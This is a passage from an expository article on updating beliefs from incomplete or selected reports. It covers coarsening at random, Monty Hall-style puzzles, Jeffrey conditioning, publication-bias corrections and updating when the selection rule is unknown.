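| 3 or 4 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 or 6 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

The agent hears {1, 2, 3, 4} after 3,000 throws, and the die shows a 3 in about 500 of them. The probability of a 3 is therefore 1/6, and the probability of a 1 is 1/3. (The same numbers are also a good worst-case answer for an agent that knows nothing about the coin.)

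Changing the coin's bias would not make naive conditioning correct for both reports. The speaker has to report {1, 2, 3, 4} after a 1 or a 2, so CAR requires the same report after every 3 and every 4. But then the speaker would never report {3, 4, 5, 6} after a 3 or a 4 and would always report it after a 5 or a 6, which violates CAR.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that, for any two overlapping reports that both sometimes arrive, CAR is possible only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. In the Monty Hall problem, both of the host's possible reports are true when the car is behind the player's door, which has probability 1/3. So no host who follows the usual rules can make naive conditioning right for both doors he might open. The same is true of the warden in the prisoners puzzle.

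If the possible reports never overlap, CAR always holds. Only one report is true in each state, so the source has no choice, and each report has likelihood 1 wherever it is true. A questionnaire that asks only for a person's decade of birth works this way. So do the records of the two medical tests, because "first negative", "first positive, second negative" and "both positive" exclude each other. No other arrangement guarantees CAR, because once two reports overlap, some protocol violates it. Silence must count as a report here too, and it overlaps with every other report because it is compatible with every state.

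CAR can still hold when reports overlap. In another of Jaeger's examples, the player has privately settled on door 1 but hasn't yet told the host, who opens one of the two doors with goats, chosen by a fair coin. He has three possible reports: "not door 1", "not door 2" and "not door 3". Wherever the car is, exactly two of them are true, and he makes each of those with probability 1/2. He is therefore equally likely to open door 3 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so if he opens it, naive conditioning is right and the player gains nothing by switching. In the usual game the host avoids door 1 because the player has chosen it, so his leaving it closed is no evidence of where the car is. Here he might have opened door 1, so his leaving it closed makes it more likely to hide the car.

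### Testing for CAR with zeros and ones

Whether CAR is possible depends only on which reports can arrive in which states. Grünwald and Halpern turn this into a test. They group together states in which exactly the same reports are true, and write a table with a row for each group and a column for each report. An entry is 1 if the report is true in that group and 0 if it isn't. For the die, the table is:

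| Die shows | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {3, 4, 5, 6} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 or 6 | 0 | 1 |

Under CAR, a report has the same probability of arriving in every state where it is true. Call this probability a for the first report and b for the second. Some report must arrive in every state, so the probabilities of the true reports in each row must add up to 1. The rows give a = 1, a + b = 1 and b = 1, which cannot all hold. In the game where the host speaks first, there is a third report, with probability c, and the rows are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). They give b + c = 1, a + c = 1 and a + b = 1, so a = b = c = 1/2. A host who favours any door when he has a choice therefore breaks CAR.

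The prior probabilities affect these equations only in that the agent leaves out rows with probability 0. If the equations have a solution with no negative numbers, CAR is possible whatever the probabilities of the remaining states are. Otherwise, it is impossible whatever those probabilities are. With three reports that all sometimes arrive, Grünwald and Halpern find that CAR is possible only in four arrangements: all three reports are always true, exactly two are always true, exactly one is always true, or two reports are always true or false together and the third is true exactly when they are false.

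Jaeger offers a check that needs no equations. CAR fails if one state allows every report that another state allows, plus at least one more. The die example fails this check because a 1 allows only the first report and a 3 allows both. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that CAR is possible. Suppose there are five states and six reports, with the reports laid out in a grid of two rows and three columns. Two states each allow the three reports in one row, and the other three each allow the two reports in one column. No state's reports include all of another's. But each state's report probabilities must sum to 1, so under CAR the six probabilities would total 2 when added by rows and 3 when added by columns, which is impossible.

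Jaeger's full criterion generalizes this contradiction. It compares two lists of states, with repeats allowed, by counting how many entries in each list allow each report. If the counts agree for every report, CAR requires the lists to be equally long. If one list has a lower count for some report and a higher count for none, that list must be shorter. CAR is possible exactly when every pair of lists meets these conditions.

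### Procedures that produce CAR

The matrix test shows whether some protocol could satisfy CAR, but not what it would look like in practice. Grünwald and Halpern describe a simple one, called CARgen, that uses sensors. Each sensor divides the states into sets that don't overlap and shows the set that contains the true state. An experimenter picks a sensor at random, without regard to the state, and reports what it shows. CARgen always satisfies CAR, because every state in the reported set leads to that report under the same choices of sensor. But it can't reproduce the host who speaks first, because any two of the three sets he can report overlap, so no two could come from the same sensor.

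Gill, van der Laan and Robins, who studied CAR in a 1997 paper, had looked for a natural procedure that covers every case. One could cheat by looking at the state and then drawing a report with whatever probability CAR demands, but an experimenter has no such control over what a sensor shows. Grünwald and Halpern's solution, CARgen*, lets the experimenter throw readings away:

1. Nature settles the state.
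2. The experimenter picks a sensor at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and reads it.
3. The experimenter either reports the reading or discards it. The probability of discarding is also fixed in advance, separately for each sensor and reading. After a discard, the experimenter goes back to step 2.

The one constraint is that the overall probability d that a round ends in a discard must be the same in every state. Suppose a round ends with the report U with probability a, which is the same for every state in U because it depends only on the choice of sensor and the discarding rule. The experimenter may need several rounds, so the probability of eventually reporting U is a(1 + d + d² + …) = a/(1 − d). If d is the same in every state, this likelihood is the same for every state in U.

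To imitate the host who speaks first, the experimenter uses three sensors, each of which detects whether the car is behind a particular door. In each round, the experimenter picks one sensor with equal probability, reports the result if it is "no", and discards the round if it is "yes". Wherever the car is, the experimenter discards a third of the rounds and reports a "no" for each of the other two doors in half of the remaining rounds.

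The die example shows what goes wrong without the constraint. Suppose one sensor separates {1, 2, 3, 4} from {5, 6}, and another separates {1, 2} from {3, 4, 5, 6}. The experimenter picks between them with a fair coin, reports the sets of four, and discards the pairs and flips again. If the roll is a 1, half the flips lead to a discard, so the experimenter always reports {1, 2, 3, 4} in the end. If the roll is a 3, nothing is discarded, and the experimenter reports {1, 2, 3, 4} only half the time. This is the protocol that made the probability of a 3 equal to 1/6.

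Grünwald and Halpern prove that CARgen* produces every protocol that satisfies CAR and no others. Jaeger's simpler procedure has the same property. It draws sets at random until one contains the true state, then reports that set. Each draw must give every state the same chance of being in the set.

Jaeger doubts that such an exact balance is common. He imagines an observation to which some process adds random noise. For example, suppose a clerk writes down a culprit's name together with names drawn at random from all the suspects. If the clerk draws every name equally often, a list of A, B and C is equally likely whichever of the three is guilty, and CAR holds. If the clerk draws C's name even slightly less often than the others, its presence on the list is some evidence that C is guilty, and CAR fails.

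CARgen doesn't have this weakness, because it works for any probabilities of choosing the sensors. Jaeger proves that CARgen can produce exactly the protocols that remain CAR when these probabilities change. These protocols satisfy a stronger condition called *coarsening completely at random*. They are also exactly the ones that can come from a process that uses no more information about the state than its report reveals. Someone who assumes CAR without the stronger condition is therefore assuming, usually without evidence, that a process happens to be perfectly balanced.

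Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, judge such protocols less harshly. They use a list of sets in which every state appears the same number of times, k. The source picks one of the k sets that contain the true state, each with probability 1/k. "Not door 1", "not door 2" and "not door 3" form such a list, with k = 2. If the source first picks one of several such lists at random, independently of the state, the result is always a CAR protocol, and every CAR protocol can be produced this way. The only requirement is a fair choice among the k sets, which Gill and Grünwald don't count as fine-tuning because coins and dice make it easy. Jaeger, however, treats a fair coin as something that could easily have been biased.

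But some CAR protocols need very long lists. Gill and Grünwald prove that the largest k needed grows with the number of states at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers. With 9 states, some protocols need a k of 34, and with 31 states, some need a k of over 1.3 million. It is hard to think of a natural process that would need such long lists. Gill and Grünwald agree that protocols that satisfy CAR but not the stronger condition must be very rare in practice.

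### Why data can't refute CAR by themselves

Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved that if the number of states is finite, an agent can't check CAR by collecting many reports, because any set of frequencies with which the reports arrive is compatible with it. Their slogan was "CAR is everything". Grünwald and Halpern answered that "sometimes CAR is nothing", because for many arrangements of reports CAR can hold only if some states have probability 0.

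Both are right, as the die shows. Suppose an observer sees only the reports, and half of them are {1, 2, 3, 4} and half {3, 4, 5, 6}. CAR could hold if the die never lands on 3 or 4, since the two reports would then never be true together. It could also hold if the die always lands on 3 or 4 and a coin picks the report. The reports are consistent with either case. But an observer who knows that the die is fair can reject both cases, and therefore CAR. The 1997 theorem is about what the reports alone can refute. Grünwald and Halpern assume that the agent also has views about which states are possible, and it may be unwilling to rule out a state just to make naive conditioning correct.

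A statistician can be in the same position as the observer who knows about the die. *Ignorability for Categorical Data* (Jaeger, 2005) shows that once the statistician restricts the states' possible distributions to some family, even a very simple one, the data can be evidence against CAR. But a bad fit can mean either that CAR is wrong or that the assumed family is.

### Why statisticians rely on it

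Although CAR is rarely possible, it is popular in statistics because missing data and unfinished follow-up often have a structure in which it can hold. In an example that Grünwald and Halpern adapt from work on a real medical study, researchers give patients a new drug and measure the change in their blood pressure. Some patients drop out. For each patient, the researchers observe either the exact change or nothing, and observing nothing is compatible with every value. CAR holds if patients are equally likely to drop out whatever their change in blood pressure is or would have been.

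This is like CARgen with two sensors, one perfect and one broken. If CAR holds, the patients who stayed are representative of everyone, which makes the study easy to analyse. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients finish the trial, and their blood pressure falls by 10 points on average. Under CAR, the estimate for all 1,000 is also 10. But if the drug did nothing for the 200 who left, the true average is 8. The records would be the same either way, so the researchers can't use them to tell which is true. In the actual study, physicians judged that the drug's effect on dropouts was very different from its effect on the others.

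Survival data work similarly. If a study ends on a date unrelated to the patients' health, it records the exact time of each death before that date and "still alive" for everyone else. The end date acts as a sensor that distinguishes between times of death before it but not between later ones. If patients have different end dates, chosen independently of their health, this amounts to picking sensors at random, as in CARgen.

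CAR is still a central assumption in this field. In *Robust estimation of occupation probabilities for coarsened multistate processes*, Maltzahn, Lukáts and Røysland (2026) use it to estimate how likely a patient is to be in a given condition, such as remission from cancer, at a given time. Their version lets the chance of dropping out depend on the patient's treatment and recorded history, including measurements such as blood pressure, but not on what happens to the patient afterwards. They also treat the choice of treatment as a form of coarsening, because it hides how each patient would have fared under the other treatment. Recording more about patients can make the assumption more plausible. For example, dropouts caused by rising blood pressure need not violate CAR if the study has measured the rise.

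CAR also simplifies estimation. Under CAR, the probability of the data is a product of two factors. One describes how patients drop out, and the other is the probability that the true values lie in the reported sets. If the two factors share no unknown quantities, a condition called *parameter distinctness*, the statistician can estimate the drug's effect from the second factor without modelling the first. If the statistician doesn't believe CAR holds, they have to model how the data went missing.

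Jaeger distinguishes *strong* CAR from *weak* CAR because of parameter distinctness. Strong CAR requires each report to be equally likely in every state compatible with it, while weak CAR exempts states that have probability 0. Suppose A and C are equally likely to be guilty of a crime and B certainly isn't. If A is guilty, an informant says "A or B" with probability 2/3. If C is guilty, the informant says "B or C" with probability 2/3. Otherwise the informant says nothing. Weak CAR holds here, but strong CAR doesn't. It would require the informant, if B were guilty, to say "A or B" with probability 2/3, "B or C" with probability 2/3 and nothing with probability 1/3, and these probabilities add up to 5/3.

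Jaeger proves that only weak CAR is equivalent to the correctness of naive conditioning. Gill, van der Laan and Robins had claimed this for strong CAR, but their proof applied Bayes' rule to events of probability 0. An agent that only updates its beliefs therefore needs just weak CAR. In estimation, though, the statistician compares distributions that may rule out different states, so what weak CAR allows can change between them. Weak CAR can therefore conflict with parameter distinctness, whereas strong CAR cannot.

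### Reports that give probabilities

Some reports don't say that the state lies in a set. A forecaster may say that rain is 70% likely, for instance. If the report gives new probabilities α₁, …, αₙ for sets U₁, …, Uₙ that cover all the states without overlapping, the agent can use *Jeffrey conditioning*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

new P(V) = α₁ × P(V | U₁) + … + αₙ × P(V | Uₙ)

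The parent who had already allowed for Mary's reluctance to confess used this rule to go from an 80% probability that she had said "yes" to an 88% probability that she had taken the cookie.

Jeffrey conditioning is another naive method, because it ignores how the report came about. Grünwald and Halpern prove that it needs its own version of CAR. The probabilities in the report must be accurate, and within each set Uᵢ the report must be equally likely in every state. Mary's parent can rely on 88% only if, when she says "no", she is just as likely to mumble whether or not she is telling the truth. If she mumbles when she lies and speaks clearly when she is innocent, 88% is too low even if the 0.8 is right.

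A report may also give probabilities for sets that overlap, or a conditional probability. A common method for such cases is to adopt the distribution that satisfies the report and is closest to the old one. The usual measure of distance is *relative entropy*, which is the sum over all states w of

P′(w) × log(P′(w)/P(w))

where P is the old distribution and P′ the new one. It is zero if the two are the same. Minimizing it gives the same answer as ordinary or Jeffrey conditioning whenever those apply.

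In 1981, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen described a case that makes this method look strange. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost in a region made up of Blue and Red territories. Each territory is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks all four areas are equally likely. Before her radio goes dead, headquarters tells her that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

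The message seems to have no bearing on whether Judy is in Red or Blue. But minimizing relative entropy raises her probability of being in Blue from 50% to about 53%. Odds of 1 to 3 would have raised it by the same amount, and any odds except even ones raise it. So before she turned on the radio, Judy could already expect to become more confident that she was in Blue. Prisoner A made the same mistake about his pardon.

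The resemblance is closest when the odds are extreme. Suppose headquarters can send only two messages, "If you are in Red, you are in the Headquarters Company area" and "If you are in Red, you are in the Second Company area". Each excludes one quarter of the region. Minimizing relative entropy is then equivalent to naive conditioning, and raises the probability of Blue to 2/3 after either message. But the messages overlap, since both are true if she is in Blue, so CAR fails. If headquarters tosses a coin to choose the message when she is in Blue, and sends the true one when she is in Red, her probability of Blue should stay at 1/2.

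In 1997, Adam Grove and Halpern built a full model of the original story in which Judy's probability of Blue also stays at 1/2. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had shown in 1986 that no such model could agree with minimizing relative entropy. Neither result removes Judy's practical difficulty, which is that she had no idea before the call what headquarters might say and could hardly have drawn up a protocol for it.

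Grünwald and Halpern show that minimizing relative entropy fails even for simpler reports. Suppose a source can send either of two reports, each giving probabilities for the same two overlapping sets. The method can be right for both reports only if, in each, updating on one of the two probabilities also gives the other its reported value. If the numbers in the reports could be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of this is zero.

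Minimizing relative entropy does much better when the report is an average over many observations. Suppose an agent learns that 10,000 throws of a fair die averaged 4.5, and wants the probability that a particular throw was a 6. The method gives about 35%, up from 1/6, which is very close to the result of conditioning the distribution over full sequences of throws on that average. The protocol also causes no trouble if the source would have reported the average whatever it was, because each sequence has only one average and so the possible reports never overlap.

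## Correcting for a known selection rule

In *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, based on lectures he gave in 1938, the physicist Arthur Eddington describes an ichthyologist who casts a net into the sea and concludes from the catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. The mesh lets anything under two inches slip through, so the ichthyologist could have reached the first conclusion by measuring the net. The catch supports the second conclusion better, but only for creatures big enough to catch, because any smaller ones without gills would have escaped.

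The net is a *selection rule*, the part of a protocol that determines which available cases reach the agent. An agent that knows the rule can correct for it.

Suppose that either all the creatures in a bay are longer than two inches, or only half of them are. A net that holds every creature longer than two inches and none that is shorter brings up ten creatures, all of them long. The net would hold only long creatures under either hypothesis, so the lengths of these ten are not evidence for either one. An agent that treated the ten as a random sample would count each as twice as probable if all the creatures are long, and would wrongly update towards that hypothesis by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

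To write the correction down, let f(x | θ) be the probability of a case x under hypothesis θ, and let s(x) be the chance that the selection rule passes x on. If the agent never hears of the cases that were held back, the likelihood of a case it does receive is

f(x | θ) × s(x) / A(θ)

where A(θ) is the sum of f(x | θ) × s(x) over every possible x. This is the overall chance, under θ, that a case gets through. The factor s(x) is the same under every hypothesis and cancels, so the whole correction comes from A(θ). Rearranging the formula for two hypotheses gives

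face-value likelihood ratio = A(θ₁)/A(θ₂) × corrected likelihood ratio

An agent that takes a report at face value therefore counts both the fact that the case got through selection and what the case looks like given that it did. It should count the first only if it would have noticed a case that didn't get through. In the bay example, all of the 1,024 comes from the fact that the case got through.

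Jaeger shows that the agent needs only one such step and doesn't have to ask in turn how it came to learn of the pair of case and report. Each pair contains exactly one report, so the reports never overlap in the space of these pairs, and there the agent can simply condition on the report it receives.

### What the agent knows about the missing cases

Data are *truncated* if the agent has no record of the missing cases, and *censored* if it at least knows how many there were. For example, patients recorded as "still alive" when a study ends are censored. Suppose someone fits a counter to the mouth of the net. If the counter shows that ten creatures swam in and the net holds ten, the ratio of 1,024 is correct after all. If it shows twenty, ten slipped out, so the creatures that swam in can't all have been long.

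Grünwald and Halpern trace the study of such problems to Rubin's work on missing data and to a 1977 paper on selectively reported data by the statisticians Philip Dawid and James Dickey. Dawid and Dickey started from the *face-value likelihood*, the likelihood a reader would use if nobody had selected anything. They worked out how selection should modify it and when it needs no modification.

For scientific journals, the answer depends on what a reader can find out about unpublished studies. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, write out the likelihood for three situations:

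| What the reader knows of unpublished studies | Factor for each published study | Factor for each unpublished study |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | f(x given θ) × s(x) / A(θ) | none |
| How many there are | f(x given θ) × s(x) | 1 − A(θ) |
| Their results | f(x given θ) × s(x) | f(x given θ) × (1 − s(x)) |

In the bottom row, s(x) and 1 − s(x) don't depend on θ, so they cancel and the reader can use every result without correcting for selection. The middle row applies when researchers announce their experiments in advance in a register. The formula in the top row is still valid in the other two situations, but it ignores some of what the reader knows.

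*Coping with Selection Effects* (2019), a primer on regression with truncated data, warns against using the face-value likelihood just because the number of unpublished studies is unknown. It explains that not using the information in the number of detections is closer to averaging over all possible totals, with a prior that favours none of them. If the prior probability of a total N is proportional to 1/N, this average is exactly the formula in the top row. An agent with real information about the total should use it. If the ichthyologist expects about twenty creatures to swim into the net and finds only ten, the difference suggests that half of them were short.

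### A journal that prints only significant results

Researchers often summarize an experiment by z, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate). Across repetitions of the experiment, z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the true effect divided by the standard error. By convention, a result is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

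Suppose that many teams test the same drug, but a journal prints only the results with z above 1.96, and readers hear nothing of the others. If the drug does nothing, 2.5% of the studies get published, with an average z of about 2.34. A reader who pooled twenty such studies at face value would get a combined z of about 10.5, which would look like overwhelming evidence that the drug works. About 780 other studies would be unpublished.

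The table shows how much evidence a published z of 2.2 or 3.0 provides. The last three columns give the likelihood of the result under each true effect, divided by its likelihood under no effect.

| True effect | Chance of publication | Average published z | 2.2 at face value | 2.2 corrected | 3.0 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.34 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 2.40 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
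| 1 | 16.9% | 2.49 | 5.5 | 0.81 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 51.6% | 2.77 | 11.0 | 0.53 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 85.1% | 3.27 | 8.2 | 0.24 | 2.6 |

At face value, a z of 2.2 is significant and favours a true effect of 2 over no effect by 11 to 1. After the correction, it slightly favours no effect over every positive effect, because 2.2 is below the average z that the journal would publish if the drug did nothing. Of the published studies of a useless drug, 56% have a z of at least 2.2, and a study needs a z of about 3.02 to be in the top 5%. Even a published z of 3.0 is modest evidence. It favours an effect of 3 over no effect by 90 to 1 at face value, but by only 2.6 to 1 after the correction.

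### One drug tested many times, or many drugs tested once

Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian needs no adjustment for selection. A Bayesian has already conditioned on all the data, he reasoned, so it can't matter whether someone chose the quantity of interest before or after looking at the results. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) contrasts his argument with the opposing view that selection changes the distribution of the data and so must change the analysis.

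This is right for a researcher who has all the results, as in the bottom row of the table of situations. It can also be right for a reader who sees only the published ones. Suppose researchers test 10,000 different drugs once each, and that 1,000 of them have a true effect of 2 and the rest do nothing. The journal prints about 516 studies of drugs that work and 225 of drugs that don't. A reader picks up one study, with a z of 2.2, and can calculate the odds that its drug works in two ways:

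- Start from all the drugs tested, with odds of 1 to 9, and multiply by the face-value ratio of 11.0.
- Start from the drugs in the journal, with odds of 516 to 225, and multiply by the corrected ratio of 0.53.

Both give odds of about 1.2 to 1, or a probability of 55%. Combining the odds of 1 to 9 with the corrected ratio would wrongly give under 6%, because that calculation leaves out the fact that drugs that work are more likely to get into the journal.

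But 6% would be right if a company had a single drug, with the same prior odds of 1 to 9, tested it over and over until z was above 1.96, and published only that last study. Like the researcher who tosses a coin until heads are ahead, the company is bound to succeed eventually, so publication itself is no evidence that the drug works, and only the corrected ratio should change the odds. The article could look the same in both situations, so the reader needs to know which one produced it.

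Dawid's argument also relies on a sensible prior. Senn (2008) traces the conflict to how the prior is specified. If twenty useless drugs are each tested once, the highest z value will average about 1.87. A Bayesian who thinks all effect sizes are equally likely will take the winner's z value at face value, and so estimate an effect of about 1.87 on average. One who expects most drugs to do very little will pull the estimate back towards zero. *Bayesian Selective Inference* points out that many Bayesian analyses at least approximately match face-value frequentist analyses, which everyone agrees fail under selection.

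### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

To compute the corrected likelihood, an agent needs a formula for how the cases are distributed under each hypothesis. If it only wants an average, it can often use *inverse-probability weighting* instead, which weights each case it receives by 1/s, where s is the chance that a case of that kind is selected.

Suppose a pond holds 800 small fish weighing 50 grams each and 200 large ones weighing 300 grams each, so the average weight is 100 grams. A net catches 10% of the small fish and half of the large ones.

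| Fish | In the pond | Chance of capture | Caught | Weight per fish | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 800 | 0.1 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Large | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 2 | 200 |

The plain average of the catch is 189 grams. The weighted average is 100 grams, which is correct. The agent calculated it without needing to know how many fish of each kind the pond held.

Weighting each fish by the inverse of its chance of capture fails with Eddington's net. Small fish have no chance of capture, so their statistical weight would be 1/0, and the catch contains none to apply it to. The weighted average is therefore 300 grams however many small fish there are. Changing the statistical weights of the large fish can't correct this without information about the small ones from another source.

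A very small chance of capture is nearly as bad as no chance. If small fish have a one in a thousand chance of being caught, each one caught counts as a thousand. About 45% of the time, the net will catch no small fish, and if it still holds 100 large ones, the estimated average weight will be 300 grams. With one small fish the estimate is 92 grams, and with two it is 73. The method gives the right number of small fish on average, but the estimate from a single cast is almost useless.

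The journal that prints only z values above 1.96 also gives the other results no chance of selection. The corrected likelihood still produced an answer because the calculation assumed a bell curve, so the part above 1.96 determines the rest. If that assumption is wrong, there may be no sign of it in the published results.

Getting each case's chance of selection right isn't always enough. Survey statisticians call selection *informative* when the agent has to take it into account, and many of their definitions are based only on each case's chance of selection. *On the definition of informative vs. ignorable nuisance process* (2019) objects that selection can also make the selected cases depend on one another. If a net always takes one whole shoal out of ten equal ones, every fish has the same 10% chance of capture and the weights make no difference. But if fish in a shoal are alike, the agent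 learns little more from a hundred of them than from one.

### Estimating a journal's rule from what it prints

Journals don't publish their selection rules, but Andrews and Kasy show how to estimate one, assuming that a study's chance of publication depends only on its z-statistic. Their method estimates only relative chances. It can show that significant results are ten times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, but not whether the chances are 100% and 10% or 50% and 5%. Relative chances are enough to correct for selection, because multiplying every chance by the same number leaves the corrected likelihood unchanged.

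One of their methods uses replications, in which a new team repeats a published experiment on new subjects. If the originals were published regardless of their results and both studies are the same size, the two results are interchangeable, so a significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. If journals hold back insignificant originals, the reverse becomes rarer, and the size of the imbalance gives the chance that an insignificant result is published relative to a significant one. The method requires replicators to report their results whatever they find.

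Their other method needs only the published studies. It assumes that large and small studies investigate effects of the same typical size, so the results of small studies should look like those of large ones with more noise added. If small studies with insignificant results are missing, selection explains their absence.

Andrews and Kasy applied both methods to 18 laboratory experiments that two leading economics journals published between 2011 and 2014. Using the replications, they estimate that an insignificant result was 2.9% as likely to be published as a significant one. Using only the original studies, they estimate 3.8%. The correction increased the number of confidence intervals (the ranges of effects compatible with each result) that included zero from 2 to 12 of the 18. In psychology, it increased the number from 11 to 45 of 73.

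The two methods rely on different assumptions, so their agreement is the best evidence for the second one. But the economics estimate of 2.9% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. It also reflects the replication team's choices as well as the journals', because the team picked the most important significant finding from each paper. The 2.9% is therefore the relative chance that a result was published and then chosen for replication.

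A low replication rate doesn't by itself show selection, though people often assume it does. If every study were published and all the true effects were zero, only 2.5% of the significant results would have a significant replication in the same direction. If all the effects were large, nearly all would. A journal that publishes everything could have any rate in between.

No replications were available for 1,000 estimates of how the minimum wage affects employment in the United States. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a 10% rise in the minimum wage lowers employment by about 0.41%. Correcting for selection reduces this to 0.18%. But part of the estimated selection rule depends heavily on modelling choices, and the same estimates could come from a strong bias against finding a positive effect on employment or from no such bias. In the main model, a significant positive effect is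 70% as likely to be published as a significant negative one. The figure is 23% if the true effects are assumed to follow a bell curve, and 117% under a method that makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution.

The main objection to the approach is that its assumptions about how results are produced may not hold. It assumes that a study's size is unrelated to the effect it investigates, which Andrews and Kasy themselves call a "strong assumption". This would fail if, for example, researchers ran larger studies when they expected smaller effects. Researchers may also try several analyses and report the most significant, which is one form of *p-hacking*. The chance that a given result is reported then depends on how the other analyses came out, and therefore on the true effect as well as on z. Andrews and Kasy extend their method to such cases. Their tests never rejected the simpler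 model, but with samples this small the tests could easily miss a violation.

The assumed distribution of true effects also causes problems for related methods. *Modeling Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses*, a blog post corrected in July 2026, reports simulations in which some studies have no effect and the rest have effects that follow a bell curve. Of the methods it compares, only the selection model, which assumes a single bell curve for all the effects, gave biased estimates.

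### What a wrong rule does to the answer

The strength of evidence from a published z of 2.2 can depend heavily on the selection rule. The table gives the result's likelihood ratio for a true effect of 2 against no effect, for readers who know nothing about the unpublished studies.

| Insignificant results, compared with significant ones | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Equally likely to be published | 11.0 |
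| 25% as likely | 5.0 |
| 10% as likely | 2.8 |
| 2.9% as likely | 1.6 |
| Never published | 1.1 |
| Never published, and neither are significant negative results | 0.53 |

Andrews and Kasy get both the 25% and the 2.9% from the same 18 economics experiments. The 2.9% comes from their full model. The 25% comes from comparing the number of results just above and just below z = 1.96, which suggests that the chance of publication jumps fourfold there. Both could be right if the chance of publication is already rising as z approaches 1.96. A reader who has to choose one number for all insignificant results would still get a ratio of 5.0 from one and 1.6 from the other.

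Strong results are much safer to rely on. Even under the harshest rule in the table, a study of a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of publication, and a study of an effective drug has at most a 100% chance, so the correction can weaken one study's evidence against "no effect" by at most a factor of 40. A z of 5 favours a true effect of 5 over no effect by about 270,000 to 1 before the correction and about 6,700 to 1 after it.

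That 2.5% is calculated from the tail of a bell curve, where real data fit the curve worst. *Selective inference with a randomized response* (2015) shows that corrected p-values can become unreliable, even in large samples, when passing the threshold is a rare event. It proposes adding random noise to a result before checking it against the threshold, so that the cut-off is no longer sharp. This helps someone designing a selection rule, but not someone reading journals that have already chosen what to publish.

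A small mistake about the selection rule compounds across studies of the same effect. Suppose ten published studies of one drug all report a z close to 2.2. If insignificant results are 10% as likely to be published as significant ones, together the studies favour a true effect of 2 over no effect by about 33,000 to 1. If the journal prints only z values above 1.96, they favour no effect by about 530 to 1.

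## Updating when the selection rule is unknown

The player in the Monty Hall problem usually doesn't know how the host chooses between two goats. Suppose again that the player has picked door 1, and that the host opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1. If he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q), which could be anything from 0 to 1/2 when q is unknown. The player can put a prior on q, consider every possible value of q, or choose the answer that does best in the worst case.

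### Putting a prior on the host's bias

A Bayesian treats q as unknown and gives it a prior. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, q averages 1/2, so the host opens door 3 with probability 1/2 when the car is behind door 1. The likelihoods are then the same as for a host who tosses a fair coin, and door 1 has probability 1/3. In a single show, only the average of q matters, and any prior with average m gives door 1 probability m/(1 + m).

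Hosts with a high q open door 3 more often, so seeing it open makes a high q more likely. It is easy to miss this and average q/(1 + q) over the uniform prior, which wrongly gives about 0.31.

A player can learn q through repeated play. Suppose the player always picks door 1, and over many shows with the same host the car is there ten times. If the host opened door 3 in nine of those ten shows, a player who started with a uniform prior on q should now expect it to be 10/12. The next time the host opens door 3, door 1 has probability 5/11, or about 45%. If he opens door 2, door 1 has probability 1/7, or about 14%. The player can also estimate q from a long record of which doors the host opened, without finding out where the car was, because the host opens door 3 in a fraction (1 + q)/3 of all shows.

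That works only because the player already knows that each door hides the car a third of the time. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2014) points out that it is usually impossible to learn from data how the data became incomplete, even though the conclusions may depend on it. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they have ever used an illegal drug, and 300 say yes, 300 say no and 400 don't reply. The true share of users could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and a survey of a million people with the same percentages would leave the same range. Where the estimate falls within that range depends on the prior about why people don't reply, and no amount of such data will correct that prior if it is wrong.

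Critics object that the prior is arbitrary. A player who knows nothing about the host could spread belief evenly over the possible answers, from 0 to 1/2, instead of over q. The average of q is then about 0.39, and the probability of door 1 is 28% instead of 33%. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, make a similar complaint about the three prisoners. They argue that neither the story nor the guard's answer supports the assumption that the guard has no preference between names, and they warn that an intuitive assumption can be as unreasonable as any other.

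The Bayesian can reply that the door numbers are interchangeable, as Gill accepts. Swapping doors 2 and 3 turns q into 1 − q, and any prior on q that the swap leaves unchanged has a mean of 1/2. The drug survey lacks this symmetry because users have reasons to stay silent that other people don't.

### Keeping every possible bias

A player who doesn't want to choose a prior can use the *generalised Bayes rule*, which means updating separately for each value of q and keeping the whole range of results. The table shows three of the possible hosts.

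| q | Chance that he opens door 3 | Door 1's probability if he opens door 3 | Door 1's probability if he opens door 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

Before the host opens a door, door 1 has probability 1/3, whatever q is. Afterwards, whichever door he opens, its probability is between 0 and 1/2, depending on q. This is an example of *dilation*, in which the range of probabilities for a claim widens whatever the agent learns. Gong and Meng trace the discovery to the statistician I. J. Good in 1974 and the first thorough study to Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman in 1993.

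Dilation can be more extreme. In an example from the statistician Peter Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way, from always matching it to never matching it. Before the first toss, the second has probability 1/2 of landing heads. Once the agent sees the first toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

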